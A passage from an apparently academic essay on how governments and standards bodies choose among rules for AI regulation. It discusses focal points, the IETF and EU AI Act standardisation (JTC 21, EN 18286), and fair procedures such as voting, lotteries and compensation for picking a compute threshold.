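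In one version of the game, both players knew what each disc was worth to each of them. In another, they knew only their own payoffs, and in a third, they didn't know any of the exact payoffs. Isoni and colleagues expected players to coordinate better when the conflict was less obvious. But players who knew only their own payoffs did no better, and possibly worse, than players who knew both. The cue helped players more when they didn't know any of the exact payoffs, but they still didn't do as well as players who knew they had no conflict.

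This suggests that vagueness about costs may not help governments agree on a threshold. Each government probably knows at least roughly how a threshold would affect its own developers, so its position is closest to that of the players who did badly.

Focal points sometimes help players coordinate even when their interests conflict. In an earlier study with the same kind of table, Isoni and colleagues found that players coordinated more often when each had a nearer disc than when the discs were equally far away, even if their preferences differed. They also cite experiments in which players coordinated using other cues, such as which player the instructions described as moving first, although the order made no strategic difference.

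Isoni and colleagues describe an experiment by Faillo and others with three options. The first gave the two players 10 and 9, the second 9 and 10, and the third 9 each. The third option was chosen by 69 percent of players. When it gave them 9 and 8, it was still the odd one out, but only 5.6 percent chose it.

An equal division can therefore be a powerful focal point, although it's hard to tell whether people choose it because it is obvious or because they think it is fair. It's less useful for choosing a number. A legislature that wanted to split the difference between 10^25 and 10^26 could take the ordinary average, 5.5 × 10^25, or the geometric mean, about 3.2 × 10^25, which is larger than the first number by the same factor as it is smaller than the second. Neither is obviously the middle, and a number in the middle needn't divide the costs equally.

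All of these experiments involved strangers who chose without talking to the other side. Governments can negotiate for years, trade concessions, and change their minds. So the results don't show that governments that prefer different thresholds will fail to agree, only that we can't assume an obvious number will be enough to make them agree.

### An institution that decides what counts as wrong

Besides announcing a rule, courts and other institutions can provide a way to classify conduct that no one anticipated. Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, argue that providing this way of classifying conduct can be enough to sustain a legal order, even if the institution has no police to enforce its decisions.

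In their model, two buyers regularly purchase goods from the same seller, who can sometimes save money by cheating one of them. Suppose the goods cost $6 to supply and sell for $10, so the seller makes $4 on an honest sale. Cheating one buyer saves $6. If only that buyer refuses to buy next month, the seller loses $4, so cheating pays. If both refuse, the seller loses $8 and would have done better to be honest (ignoring that next month's money is worth slightly less). The buyers therefore need to boycott together to deter cheating.

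The buyers may not agree about what counts as cheating. A delivery that arrives a day late might be a disaster for a buyer who keeps no stock but make no difference to one with a full warehouse. Neither the seller nor the other buyer can tell in advance what each buyer will regard as wrongful. Hadfield and Weingast propose an institution that publishes a common classification, which they call a common logic. If the institution classifies the late delivery as wrongful, both buyers boycott the seller, and everyone knows beforehand that they will.

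In the model, a buyer joins a boycott over someone else's delivery to show the others that they still find the system worthwhile. If one buyer stays out, the other buyer and the seller will conclude that joint boycotts are over, and the buyer who stayed out will lose the protection they gave too.

Whether this protection is worth having depends on how often the institution condemns what the buyer objects to. Suppose that joining a boycott costs a buyer $6 in skipped purchases, and that undeterred cheating costs them an average of $4 a month. If the institution condemns half of what the buyer regards as cheating, effective boycotts save $2 a month, and the buyer recovers the $6 in three months. If it condemns only a tenth, this takes 15 months, and the buyer may well not join.

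Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the classification must have several features that philosophers associate with the rule of law. It has to be general and impersonal, so that each buyer can expect to benefit from it, and stable, so that people can predict future decisions from past ones. It also has to be public and open to new kinds of complaint.

These are mostly requirements of form, but they do rule out some technical standards. A compute threshold that the government kept secret or changed every month would not help developers coordinate. A rule about "powerful models" that left each developer to decide what "powerful" means would not help much either. But published, stable thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 meet these requirements equally well. Even the generality requirement is weak, because a legislature could meet it by choosing a number that only one company exceeds, without naming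 the company.

The model does limit content in one way, by requiring the classification to condemn enough of what each buyer objects to. This requirement resembles the test for an eligible rule. More than one classification could meet the requirement, so the buyers might still disagree about which is best.

The limit also protects only the people whose cooperation the system needs. If the seller's factory pollutes a river, the people downstream are not part of any boycott, and a classification that ignores them could still work well for the buyers. Standards that AI companies write for themselves can have the same fault.

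Hadfield and Weingast don't claim to settle which classification people should have. Their examples of institutions that could provide one include the United States Supreme Court, rabbinical teachings and the Archbishop of Hamburg, which would presumably disagree on some classifications. They leave how people choose among these institutions for future work.

### Expecting a rule and choosing it

A focal point can explain why people follow a rule, and it can justify them in expecting others to follow it. It's less clear that a focal point can justify the choice of that rule.

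In pure coordination, the obviousness of an option can justify choosing it. If someone asks the students in Chicago why they met at the Sears Tower, "because it was obvious" is a complete answer. Neither would have preferred the AT&T Building, and choosing the obvious place improved their chances of meeting.

Now suppose the friends have different tastes, and A goes to Luigi's, messages B to say so, and switches off the phone. B will expect to find A there and will go too. But A can't defend choosing Luigi's by pointing to that expectation, because A created it and could have created the same expectation about Fabio's.

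A legislature that announces a threshold is in much the same position as A. Developers may come to expect each other to follow whichever number it announces, so that expectation can't be the legislature's reason for picking one number over another.

It's different if people already expect a particular standard. When most drivers keep right by habit, a law telling them to keep right will cause fewer accidents than one telling them to keep left. If the sides are otherwise equal, that is enough to justify the choice. Similarly, if developers already expected a 10^26 threshold and had organised their records around it, this would count in favour of 10^26. But a legislator who believed that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations were dangerous could reasonably think that safety mattered more than some wasted record-keeping.

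The source of the expectation would also matter. A company that prefers 10^26 could spend a year publicising that number and then tell legislators that everyone expects it. The claim might be true, and the expectation might make 10^26 easier to adopt. But developers that wanted a different number, and people who wanted a safer one, would have no reason to consider the company's publicity a fair way to choose the number.

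## Technical standards that favour some parties

The engineers, companies and officials who write technical standards often talk to each other for years, which the strangers in those experiments could not do. Most of them want a common standard from the start, but they still disagree about which one because each would gain more from some standards than from others.

### Life on the Pareto frontier

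Imagine two neighbouring countries that share ten radio channels. If both transmit on the same channel, their signals interfere and listeners hear only noise. Without an agreement, each country has two clear channels. Both are better off if each takes four and they leave the other two empty, and better still if each takes five.

Beyond that point, neither country can gain a channel unless the other loses one. Economists call the set of such outcomes the Pareto frontier. Five channels each is on the frontier, and so is a split of seven and three. Any division of all ten channels that gives each country at least three is on the frontier and beats having no agreement. An engineer can help the countries reach the frontier by finding a use for the two empty channels, but has no engineering grounds for favouring one point on it over another.

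The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power: Life on the Pareto Frontier* (1991) that states' disputes about communications are mostly of this kind. He thought that the states he studied mostly disagreed about which efficient outcome to choose, and that power decided the matter. Other scholars of international regimes (the principles, rules and procedures that states share in some area) had concentrated on how states get information and monitor each other. If those were the main obstacles, a well-designed institution could make some states better off at no one's expense.

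He compared four fields:

| Field | What states disagreed about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Radio broadcasting | Basic principles, with power very unequal | No regime |
| Remote sensing | Basic principles, with power very unequal | No regime |
| Radio spectrum | Little before the 1970s, then who should get what | A regime that changed as relative power changed |
| Telecommunications | Little before the 1980s, then who should get what | A regime that changed as relative power changed |

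Remote sensing means observing the earth from a distance, usually by satellite. A country with satellites can photograph its neighbours without their help, and a country with powerful transmitters can broadcast across a border without permission. Krasner found that the stronger states did as they pleased in both fields. Like the small developer that gets 5 without a common rule, they had no reason to accept any rule on offer.

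Even a strong state can't prevent radio interference by itself, so states that wanted clear channels needed an agreement. As long as they cared mainly about avoiding interference, they had little to disagree about. New technologies later changed what they wanted and how much bargaining power each had. They still needed common rules but disagreed about which ones, and Krasner attributes the outcomes mainly to their relative bargaining power.

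New technology could change which divisions of the radio spectrum countries will accept. Suppose two countries are dividing ten channels, and both prefer an even split to no agreement. Then one country builds transmitters so strong that it would have six clear channels without an agreement, while its neighbour would have one. The stronger country will now insist on at least seven channels, and its neighbour would accept as few as two. The stronger country can demand more because it has less to lose if the talks fail, not because anyone has discovered a better way to divide the spectrum.

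Krasner may have overestimated the role of power, since his four fields all come from communications and it's easy to conclude in hindsight that whoever got the better terms had more power. But the coordination argument has a problem even if he did. He accepts that every party would have been worse off without the regimes that states created, but the same could be true of regimes that they rejected. Even if power explains the choice, that gives the weaker states no reason to think it was a good one.

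### How a standard can favour one side

Technical standards can also divide gains unequally, although this is harder to see than with radio channels. If a standard requires a technique that one company has patented, that company's rivals may have to pay for a licence. The economist Timothy Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, also points out that companies want to avoid redesigning their products. A company whose product already fits the standard can keep selling it while competitors redesign theirs.

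The cost of compliance can favour large companies even if every company has to meet the same requirements. If the paperwork for a standard costs €200,000 a year, that is 10 percent of revenue for a company that earns €2 million, but only 0.02 percent for one that earns €1 billion. The larger company may dislike the paperwork but still be glad that its competitors have to do it. A compute threshold can also favour some developers, by exempting those whose models fall just below it.

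European legislators have tried to reduce this burden. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, a set of procedures for controlling how they design, test and document their products. The Act originally offered a simplified version only to the smallest companies. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amends the Act, extends this option to all small and medium-sized companies.

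A seat on the committee that writes the standard is valuable too. Members can steer a draft towards what their employers already do, and they learn what it will require before anyone else does. But somebody has to pay them to attend meetings for years, which is easier for a large company than for a start-up or a charity.

A standard that benefits its sponsor may still be the best one available. A company may have patented a technique because it was an improvement, and its product may be popular because it works well. But a company's recommendation that everyone adopt its technique is weak evidence that the technique is best, because the company would profit whether or not it is.

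### What conflict does to a committee

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards for the Internet, such as the rules for sending packets of data between networks. Its early members were mainly academics and government researchers. As the Internet became commercial, the share of participants from companies and other private organisations grew from about half in 1993 to over 80 percent in 2001. Microsoft and AOL submitted rival proposals for instant messaging, and Cisco clashed with two start-ups over wireless access points.

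Simcoe studied whether such conflicts slowed the committees down. He collected 3,521 drafts submitted to IETF working groups between 1993 and 2003, and analysed the 2,601 that were revised at least once. For each draft, he looked at the working group's mailing list over the previous year and calculated the share of email domains that belonged to dot-com or dot-net organisations, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

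Even if working groups with more company representatives were slower, they might have been working on harder problems. To check this, their standards can be compared with documents that the IETF publishes but does not endorse as standards, such as advice on how to implement one. These documents go through the same publication process, often in the same working group, but companies have much less reason to fight over them. If hard problems were causing the delay, these documents should take longer too.

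Suppose standards take 300 days longer in a commercial working group than in an academic one, while unendorsed documents take 66 days longer. Harder technology or a slow chair may explain the 66 days, and conflict over the standards might explain the other 234.

Simcoe estimated that each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time it took to agree on a standard. Commercial participation in the committees rose by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of 234 days, or about eight months. For comparison, the average standard took 774 days from first draft to final revision.

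This method assumes that hard problems delay both kinds of document equally, but engineers might need longer to agree on an exact specification than on advice about using it. Authors might also give up on making a draft a standard after meeting resistance, which would put some contentious drafts in the comparison group. To deal with this second problem, Simcoe counted words such as "must" and "shall" in the first version of each draft, since these indicate whether its authors originally meant it to be a standard.

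Delay isn't always bad, because proposals can improve while the committee argues. In Simcoe's mathematical model, the parties take too long only if they gain from having their own proposal win and it is costly to compensate the losers.

A company can gain by delaying agreement on a standard, even when the delay leaves the companies worse off overall. In a simplified example, company A's proposal is ready, and adopting it now would give A 10 and company B 4. If B holds out for another round, the round costs each company 1, but B has a 40 percent chance of getting its own proposal adopted, which would give B 10 and A 4. B can expect 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 − 1 = 5.4 from holding out, which is more than 4, so it holds out. The delay costs the two companies a total of 2. A could afford to pay B to settle, but standards committees often restrict such payments.

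B would do better under A's proposal than with no common standard. It can still rationally delay agreement, because it can do so without giving up the chance of agreeing later. Reminding B how much everyone needs a standard would not change its calculation.

The delay may help to identify the best proposal, but the fact that a proposal outlasted its rivals is only modest evidence that it was the best one. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, by Farrell and Simcoe, models this process as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. A company that knows its proposal is good has more reason to hold out, so waiting can favour better proposals. But a company that expects large patent royalties also has more reason to hold out. Farrell and Simcoe find that an immediate random choice can work better or worse than waiting, and that a neutral party who breaks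 deadlocks can improve on both.

### Who gets their way

Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe note in *Setting International Standards* (2003) that different national product standards often inhibit trade, while international standards increasingly help to liberalise it. An exporter therefore has good reason to want an international standard, and just as much reason to want it to match what its factory already makes.

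In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli studied private bodies that write international rules, including the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They found that rule-making by technical experts is highly political, but that influence depends on whether a country's standards bodies can provide information in time and present a unified position, rather than on the economic power of states. They found that this ability differs particularly between the United States and Europe.

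Timing matters partly because, according to Büthe and Mattli in *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, the procedures of ISO and IEC reward early involvement. If one country's companies agree on a draft before the first meeting, everyone else will have to spend that meeting proposing changes to it. A country with a larger economy may do worse if its companies arrive late with three different proposals.

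This seems to contradict Krasner, who thought the outcome depended mainly on national power. But Krasner studied disputes between states, some of which could do what they wanted without an agreement. The experts on the committees Büthe and Mattli studied have to get a text approved, and a good draft may help them more than having a large economy behind them.

Being well prepared is at least a better reason to win than being powerful, because a committee that gets good information early may write a better standard. Being united is different, because a country's companies can unite behind a bad proposal, and their unity will still help them get it adopted.

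### Europe's standards for AI

The AI Act states the duties for high-risk AI systems in general terms and leaves the technical details to harmonised standards, an approach the EU has used for product laws since 1985. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21, which they established in June 2021. According to the European Commission's reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the Commission requests a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then benefits from a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements the standard covers.

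CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced EN 18286, a standard on quality management systems and the first published in support of the EU AI Act. The standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published the reference to it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026), providers that implement the standard will be presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act.

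The presumption of conformity is a strong reason to follow EN 18286. A company could design its own system, but then it would have to persuade the authorities that the system was good enough. The presumption would be just as strong a reason to follow a different standard if the Commission had accepted that one instead.

Europe could have had a common standard for quality management much sooner by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that ISO and IEC published in 2023. But the European Commission decided that it wouldn't satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, because it used a fundamentally different concept of risk and had a different overall objective. A company might call anything that threatens its plans a risk, whereas the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

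The Commission evidently thought that a standard's content mattered enough to justify rejecting an existing one and waiting for another. Rejecting it would have made little sense if all that mattered was having some standard.

### Why the standards were late

Many of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but most of the standards weren't ready. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the standards organisations' limited resources, the novelty of some of the Act's requirements, and the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee. In a blog post for the AI Standards Hub, Smith also describes heated debates among the hundreds of experts about working methods, participation rules and governance.

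The European Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and also found technical problems with their level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

CEN and CENELEC then decided to shorten the procedure. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft may skip the formal vote if it gets a positive result in the enquiry, the stage when members and stakeholders can comment on it. The committee will then deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. The organisations call this an exceptional and temporary measure. CMS, another law firm, reports that CEN and CENELEC also planned a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts, and that several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus.

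Publishing a standard before dealing with objections makes sense if companies urgently need something to follow. But the people who object have to accept the current version in the meantime, and by the time the committee considers their comments, companies may have built their procedures around it.

In July 2026 the EU used the Digital Omnibus on AI to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. For systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators' reasons included late standards and guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. They thought keeping the original dates would raise the cost of compliance too much.

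The postponement is good evidence that legislators valued having some standard. They delayed important duties by more than a year partly because companies had no common way to comply. But any draft that satisfied the Commission would have solved that problem.

It's harder to know how much of the delay came from disagreements about content. The work was complex and unfamiliar, and could have taken just as long even if everyone had wanted the same thing. The arguments about participation rules suggest that members expected to disagree, since it matters less who decides when everyone wants the same result. But JTC 21 has no equivalent of the unendorsed documents that Simcoe used to separate conflict from ordinary delay.

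Every company in Simcoe's model loses something by waiting. JTC 21 differs because, once late standards can postpone the law, a company that dislikes the duties may gain from the delay. A job applicant whom an AI system rejects unfairly, meanwhile, goes without the Act's protections for another 16 months. The company might prefer no standard to any that the Commission would accept. That gives it a motive to stall, but this does not show that any company did.

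Legislators could have removed this motive by keeping the original date, but then companies that had worked hard on the standards would have suffered for the delay too. The European Commission could also have written its own "common specifications", which the Act allows. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. A common standard therefore did not strictly depend on consensus in the committee.

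### Experts behind closed doors

The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, which says a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards. The group wants the public to know whom the experts work for, which clients the consultants represent, and what the committees discuss.

The European Commission replies that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the result. It says that banning people with a conflict of interest, as it does in its own expert groups, would exclude the providers of AI systems, who know most about those systems. It adds that the committee works by consensus, that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and that the Commission checks the finished standard against the Act. The European Parliament and member states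 can also object to a standard after publication.

This is a good reason to ask engineers how to measure a hiring system's error rate, but a weaker reason to let them decide how many qualified applicants the system may wrongly reject. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* similarly distinguishes the technical choices that the standards organisations will have to make from the "broader discretionary choices" they will also have to make about protecting fundamental rights.

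The European Commission and the campaign group also disagree about who sits on the committee. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. But it has no official statistics, and the membership list does not give professional affiliations. An "independent" expert could be a consultant whose clients include a large AI company. Outsiders can't easily check either side's claim, because the committee's working documents are confidential and its code of conduct restricts what members may reveal about each other.

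Some groups representing other interests do seem to have influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for several of the main standards, including the one on quality management. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that they contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. If Büthe and Mattli are right about the advantages of early involvement, this may have helped ANEC more than commenting on a finished draft would have.

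Some groups have less influence than their presence suggests. ECOS, which represents environmental interests, seems to follow the work without participating actively in technical discussions. The European Commission acknowledges that such organisations struggle with the length and cost of the process, although they receive EU grants. A large company can keep several engineers on a committee for years, and the number of people it sends does not show how much of the text they wrote.

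Consensus in JTC 21 is little evidence that a standard is acceptable to people who have no one there to object for them, such as rejected job applicants. They can comment during the public enquiry, but this helps them less if the committee can leave their comments for the next version.

In November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency in how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing the experts' affiliations would help people judge whether the experts agreed on a limit for wrongful rejections because it protects applicants or because it suits their own employers. It would not settle what that limit should be.

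## Fair ways to choose among eligible rules

A standards committee would still have to choose a limit for wrongful rejections even if everyone knew whom its experts worked for. Similarly, a legislature that knows who gains from each of two eligible thresholds must still choose between them. It could pick one outright, or it could use a procedure that people would accept as fair whichever threshold was chosen.

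### Picking and choosing

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). People choose when they take an option because they prefer it, and pick when they take one despite being indifferent between the options. Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of a bowl of candies that all look the same. A guest who wants a candy and may take only one has a good reason to take one but no reason to take any particular one.

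Sunstein argues in *Cass Sunstein: Picking vs. Choosing* that government officials sometimes do well to pick, and that picking is easier than choosing. If two governments need a common format for incident reports, someone should just decide whether the date goes before the time, rather than have a committee spend a month on it.

But the guest picks only for himself. A legislature that doesn't care whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26 is picking for developers and members of the public who do care. If the small developer asks why it must comply with 10^25, the legislature needs a better answer than that it had to pick one of them.

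Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, lists four ways to decide when the reasons a person knows of don't single out an option: picking, randomising, deferring and judging. When other people have something at stake, randomising has an advantage over picking. An official who picks the first number that comes to mind may favour a company without noticing, and tossing a coin rules this out.

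### When an agency's reasons run out

Vermeule (2017) argues in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* that government agencies may sometimes decide arbitrarily and that courts should let them. He distinguishes first-order reasons, which favour one option over the others, from second-order reasons, which favour choosing one of the options but no particular one. The guest with the candies has only a second-order reason.

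One of Vermeule's cases is about the flat-tailed horned lizard. The law required the US Secretary of the Interior to decide whether to list it as a threatened species, but nobody knew how many lizards there were. The usual method of estimating their numbers, counting droppings, had turned out to be worthless, and a newer method had not yet produced reliable figures. The secretary found that the lizard was surviving in most of its range, and a court rejected that finding because the evidence didn't support it. Vermeule objects that the evidence didn't support the opposite finding either, so the court could have rejected that on the same ground.

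Another case comes closer to a coordination argument. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, had to decide whether a savings product counted as an annuity. In Vermeule's simplified version, either answer would promote competition by ending the legal uncertainty, and nobody could tell which would promote it more. A court might object that ending the uncertainty doesn't explain why the agency chose one answer over the other, since either would have done so.

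This is also the objection to "We need a rule, so this rule", and Vermeule thinks a court would be wrong to act on it. He argues that if the court strikes down the agency's answer, the uncertainty returns, which is worse than either answer. He is right, but this shows only that the court should let the agency's answer stand, not that it was better than the alternative.

Vermeule thinks an agency in this position could even flip a coin. Justice Stephen Breyer once imagined an official flipping a coin to decide which side of the road people should drive on, but he denied that another flip would justify changing the rule later.

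Vermeule's argument for allowing arbitrary choices assumes that the agency is trying in good faith to maximise overall welfare and has already gathered all the information that is worth its cost. He agrees with a court that stopped the National Park Service from letting more cruise ships into Glacier Bay, Alaska, without a full study of the effects, because the agency could have resolved its doubts cheaply. Similarly, an agency that could easily find out how many AI models fall between 10^25 and 10^26 operations should do so before flipping a coin. *Thin Rationality Review* (Gersen and Vermeule, 2016) argues more broadly that agencies often have good reason to decide arbitrarily because they are short of time, information and resources.

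Vermeule's argument is less convincing when the parties' stakes differ. In the original example, the 10^25 threshold gives the large developer 4, the small developer 1 and the public 5, while the 10^26 threshold gives them 3, 4 and 3. Both add up to 10, so an agency that wants to maximise the total has no first-order reason to prefer either and may flip a coin. But under 10^26 the small developer gets four times as much and the public gets two fifths less. These differences are reasons for and against each threshold, even though they cancel out in the total.

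So the agency's reasons conflict in this case, whereas with the lizards they had run out. Somebody has to decide how much each party's loss matters. A legislature writing the statute can't say, as an agency might, that the statute requires it to look only at the total.

The same problem can arise when nobody knows the payoffs. Vermeule argues that when nobody can attach probabilities to the outcomes, more than one level of caution can be rational, and courts should let agencies decide how much weight to give the worst case. Suppose the 10^25 threshold gives a certain total of 8, while 10^26 gives 12 if the models between the thresholds are harmless and 2 if they are dangerous. An agency that weighs the two cases equally values 10^26 at 7 and adopts 10^25. An agency that gives the worst case a weight of 30 percent values 10^26 at 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 12 = 9 and adopts 10^26.

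Vermeule would let both decisions stand. But if developers get most of the 12 and the public suffers most of the harm when the total is 2, the agency is also deciding how much risk some people should bear for the benefit of others. The agency's taste for risk doesn't justify that decision to the people who bear the risk.

An agency might also hide a favour to a company by claiming that its reasons had run out. Vermeule replies that agencies can lie about their reasons in any kind of case. He suggests that if a court suspects an agency never flipped the coin, it can demand that the agency do so in court.

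### Five procedures, different answers

When the parties' reasons conflict, they can look for a procedure that settles the matter fairly. Here is what five procedures would do with the two thresholds:

| Procedure | Result | Information about payoffs it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 10^25, by two to one | Only how each party ranks the options |
| Largest product of gains | 10^26, by 36 to 20 | How much each party gains, on its own scale |
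| Best outcome for the worst-off | 10^26, by 3 to 1 | Payoffs on a scale common to all parties |
| Even lottery | Expected payoffs of 3.5, 2.5 and 4 | None |
| 10^25 with compensation | Payoffs of 3, 4 and 3 | Payoffs that one party can transfer to another |

The large developer and the public both prefer 10^25, so it wins a majority vote. The vote counts only who prefers what, so the small developer's loss of 3 gets no more weight than the large developer's gain of 1. This makes a vote easy to run, but it also lets a majority choose a rule that isn't eligible. The large developer and the public both prefer a licence to no common rule, although it would leave the small developer at −3. They would vote for the licence over 10^26, though not over 10^25. The parties could restrict the vote to eligible rules, but they would first have to agree on how well each of them would do without a rule.

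The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the option with the largest product of the parties' gains. The 10^25 threshold scores 4 × 1 × 5 = 20, and 10^26 scores 3 × 4 × 3 = 36. When two options have the same total gain, as these do, the product tends to be larger for the one that spreads the gains more evenly.

This method doesn't require anyone to compare one party's payoffs with another's. If the large developer measured its gains in units half the size, its gains would double and the products would become 40 and 72, so 10^26 would still win. But the result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the public gets 2.5 without a common rule, because ordinary liability law already protects it fairly well. The public's gains are then 2.5 and 0.5, the products are 10 and 6, and 10^25 wins.

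Protecting the worst-off means choosing the option whose lowest payoff is highest. Under 10^25 the small developer gets only 1, while under 10^26 nobody gets less than 3, so this rule chooses 10^26. It does require the parties' payoffs to be on a common scale. If one unit on the small developer's scale were worth five on everyone else's, its payoffs would be 5 under 10^25 and 20 under 10^26. The lowest payoff would then be 4 under 10^25 (the large developer's) and 3 under 10^26 (the large developer's and the public's), so the rule would choose 10^25.

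These payoffs also measure how much each party gains from a rule, not how well off that party is. A start-up with rich investors may gain less than the public does and still not be the party that most needs protection.

Lotteries are arguably fair when two people want different things equally strongly. MacIntosh (1992), in *Buridan and the Circumstances of Justice*, considers two people who get nothing unless they both do the same thing, but who disagree about which thing to do. He argues that if they draw lots, the loser can't object, because each had an equal chance of getting the better deal, no fairer procedure was available, and the loser would have done even worse without the draw.

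The friends who disagree about Luigi's and Fabio's are in this position. If they flip one coin and both follow it, each can expect (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, which is better than the 1 that a friend gets by always giving in. If each flips a separate coin instead, they will meet only half the time and can expect 0.75 each. MacIntosh also considers whether one of them could avoid the need for a lottery by moving first, but he answers that both would then try to move first, and they would fail to meet.

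His argument is harder to apply to the thresholds. An even lottery gives each party an equal chance of its favourite, but the small developer still expects only 2.5 while the public expects 4. A lottery with a one in four chance of 10^25 would be more equal, with expected payoffs of 3.25, 3.25 and 3.5, but the parties could design it only if they agreed on the payoffs. Whatever the odds, the small developer gets only 1 if it loses the draw, and compensation might have given it more.

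Under 10^25, the small developer could receive 1 from the large developer and 2 from the public. The parties would then end up with 3, 4 and 3, the same as under 10^26, so compensation would give them no reason to prefer either threshold. If safety research showed that 10^25 was worth 6 to the public instead of 5, the same payments would leave them with 3, 4 and 4. The public would then do better than under 10^26, and nobody would do worse.

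Compensation can therefore make a more productive rule acceptable to those who would otherwise lose from it, provided that money can make up for their losses. Money can replace a company's lost profit, but it may not restore what a person loses when an AI model harms them. It may also be wrong to make the public pay. If the small developer gains from the higher threshold only because it can skip safety tests, compensating it for the 10^25 threshold means paying it to take precautions it already owed to other people.

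The large developer and the public will probably find majority voting the fairest of these procedures, while the small developer will probably prefer maximizing the product of gains or protecting the worst-off. They might all be sincere, but they now disagree about procedures much as they disagreed about thresholds.

### Waldron's case for majority decision

Waldron thinks that people who need a common decision but disagree about it should take a majority vote. Some of his opponents would instead choose whichever procedure was most likely to produce the right result. He replies that people need a procedure because they disagree about which result is right, so this test would "reproduce not resolve" their problem, as Latham-Gambi quotes him.

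The parties probably disagree about the payoffs, which is a good argument against using some of the five procedures to set a threshold. A legislator who thinks models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations are dangerous will say the public gains 5 from the lower threshold, and one who thinks these models are harmless will say it gains nothing. Until the parties settle this, they can't calculate the product of gains, identify the worst-off party or work out the compensation, though they can still hold a vote or flip a coin.

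Waldron prefers the vote because it takes account of everyone's opinion and gives each the same weight (*Law and Disagreement*, 1999). The political theorist Charles Beitz had objected that treating people as equals also involves caring about the results they have to live with. Waldron answers that people disagree about which results treat them as equals, so they can't use that test to decide on everyone's behalf.

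Latham-Gambi suggests another reason to set aside disputes about results when designing a procedure. If the procedure favours one side's view from the start, people on the other side can't see themselves as full participants in the decision. He adds that a random choice may be fair, but it isn't something a community does together.

Waldron defends votes among citizens or their representatives, not among a large developer, a small developer and the public. Giving a company one vote and millions of people one vote between them wouldn't treat people as equals. Members of a legislature can also vote for the threshold they think is right, whether or not they gain from it. The two-to-one result therefore illustrates how majority voting works but doesn't show that a real legislature would choose 10^25.

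The philosopher David Estlund objects in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that fairness alone doesn't explain why people should vote, since flipping a coin is fair too. He thinks democratic decisions have authority partly because democracy tends to do better than chance, by standards that people with different reasonable views can accept. A defender of Waldron could reply that a coin ignores everyone's opinion. But a legislature could have its members write down their preferred thresholds and draw one ballot at random. If 60 percent of them preferred 10^25, that threshold would have a 60 percent chance of winning. This method takes account of opinions and gives each member's ballot the same chance, yet few people would want to make laws this way, presumably partly because they expect debate and voting to produce better laws. If so, the quality of the results matters as well as fairness.

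Thomas Christiano, another philosopher of democracy, objects that people disagree about procedures as well as about justice, so if disagreement rules out a test of results, it should also rule out majority decision. Any procedure for choosing a procedure would face the same difficulty. This is a serious problem for anyone who claims that majority decision is neutral, because the small developer can reasonably say that giving everyone an equal vote ignores how much each person stands to lose.

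Christiano doesn't claim that his own defence of democracy, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), is neutral. He holds that justice requires institutions to treat people as equals in a way they can all see, and that giving each person an equal say does this. For the same reason, a majority may not take away other people's votes or basic liberties. A 10^25 threshold doesn't take either from a small developer. But Christiano also worries about minorities who lose nearly every vote. If small developers lost ten votes with the same payoffs as this one, they would get 10 in total instead of 40, and it would be harder to tell them they had an equal say.

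These objections weaken the claim that a majority vote is the only fair way to decide, but they don't make voting a bad way. When legislators can't agree on the payoffs or on what fairness requires, they still have to decide, and they can do so by voting.

### Leaving the choice to experts

A legislature could instead let experts set the threshold, an example of what Stone calls deferring. Experts can correct mistakes about the payoffs. If they showed that 10^25 was worth only 2 to the public instead of 5, the public would prefer 10^26 and the vote would go the other way.

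As with the limit for wrongful rejections, experts are less helpful when the parties disagree about whether a gain of 2 for the public is worth a loss of 3 for a small company. Vermeule makes a similar point about uncertainty. Agencies need experts to find out where the evidence ends, but experts can't single out one option beyond that point. Persistent disagreement among experts is some evidence that the agency has reached that point.

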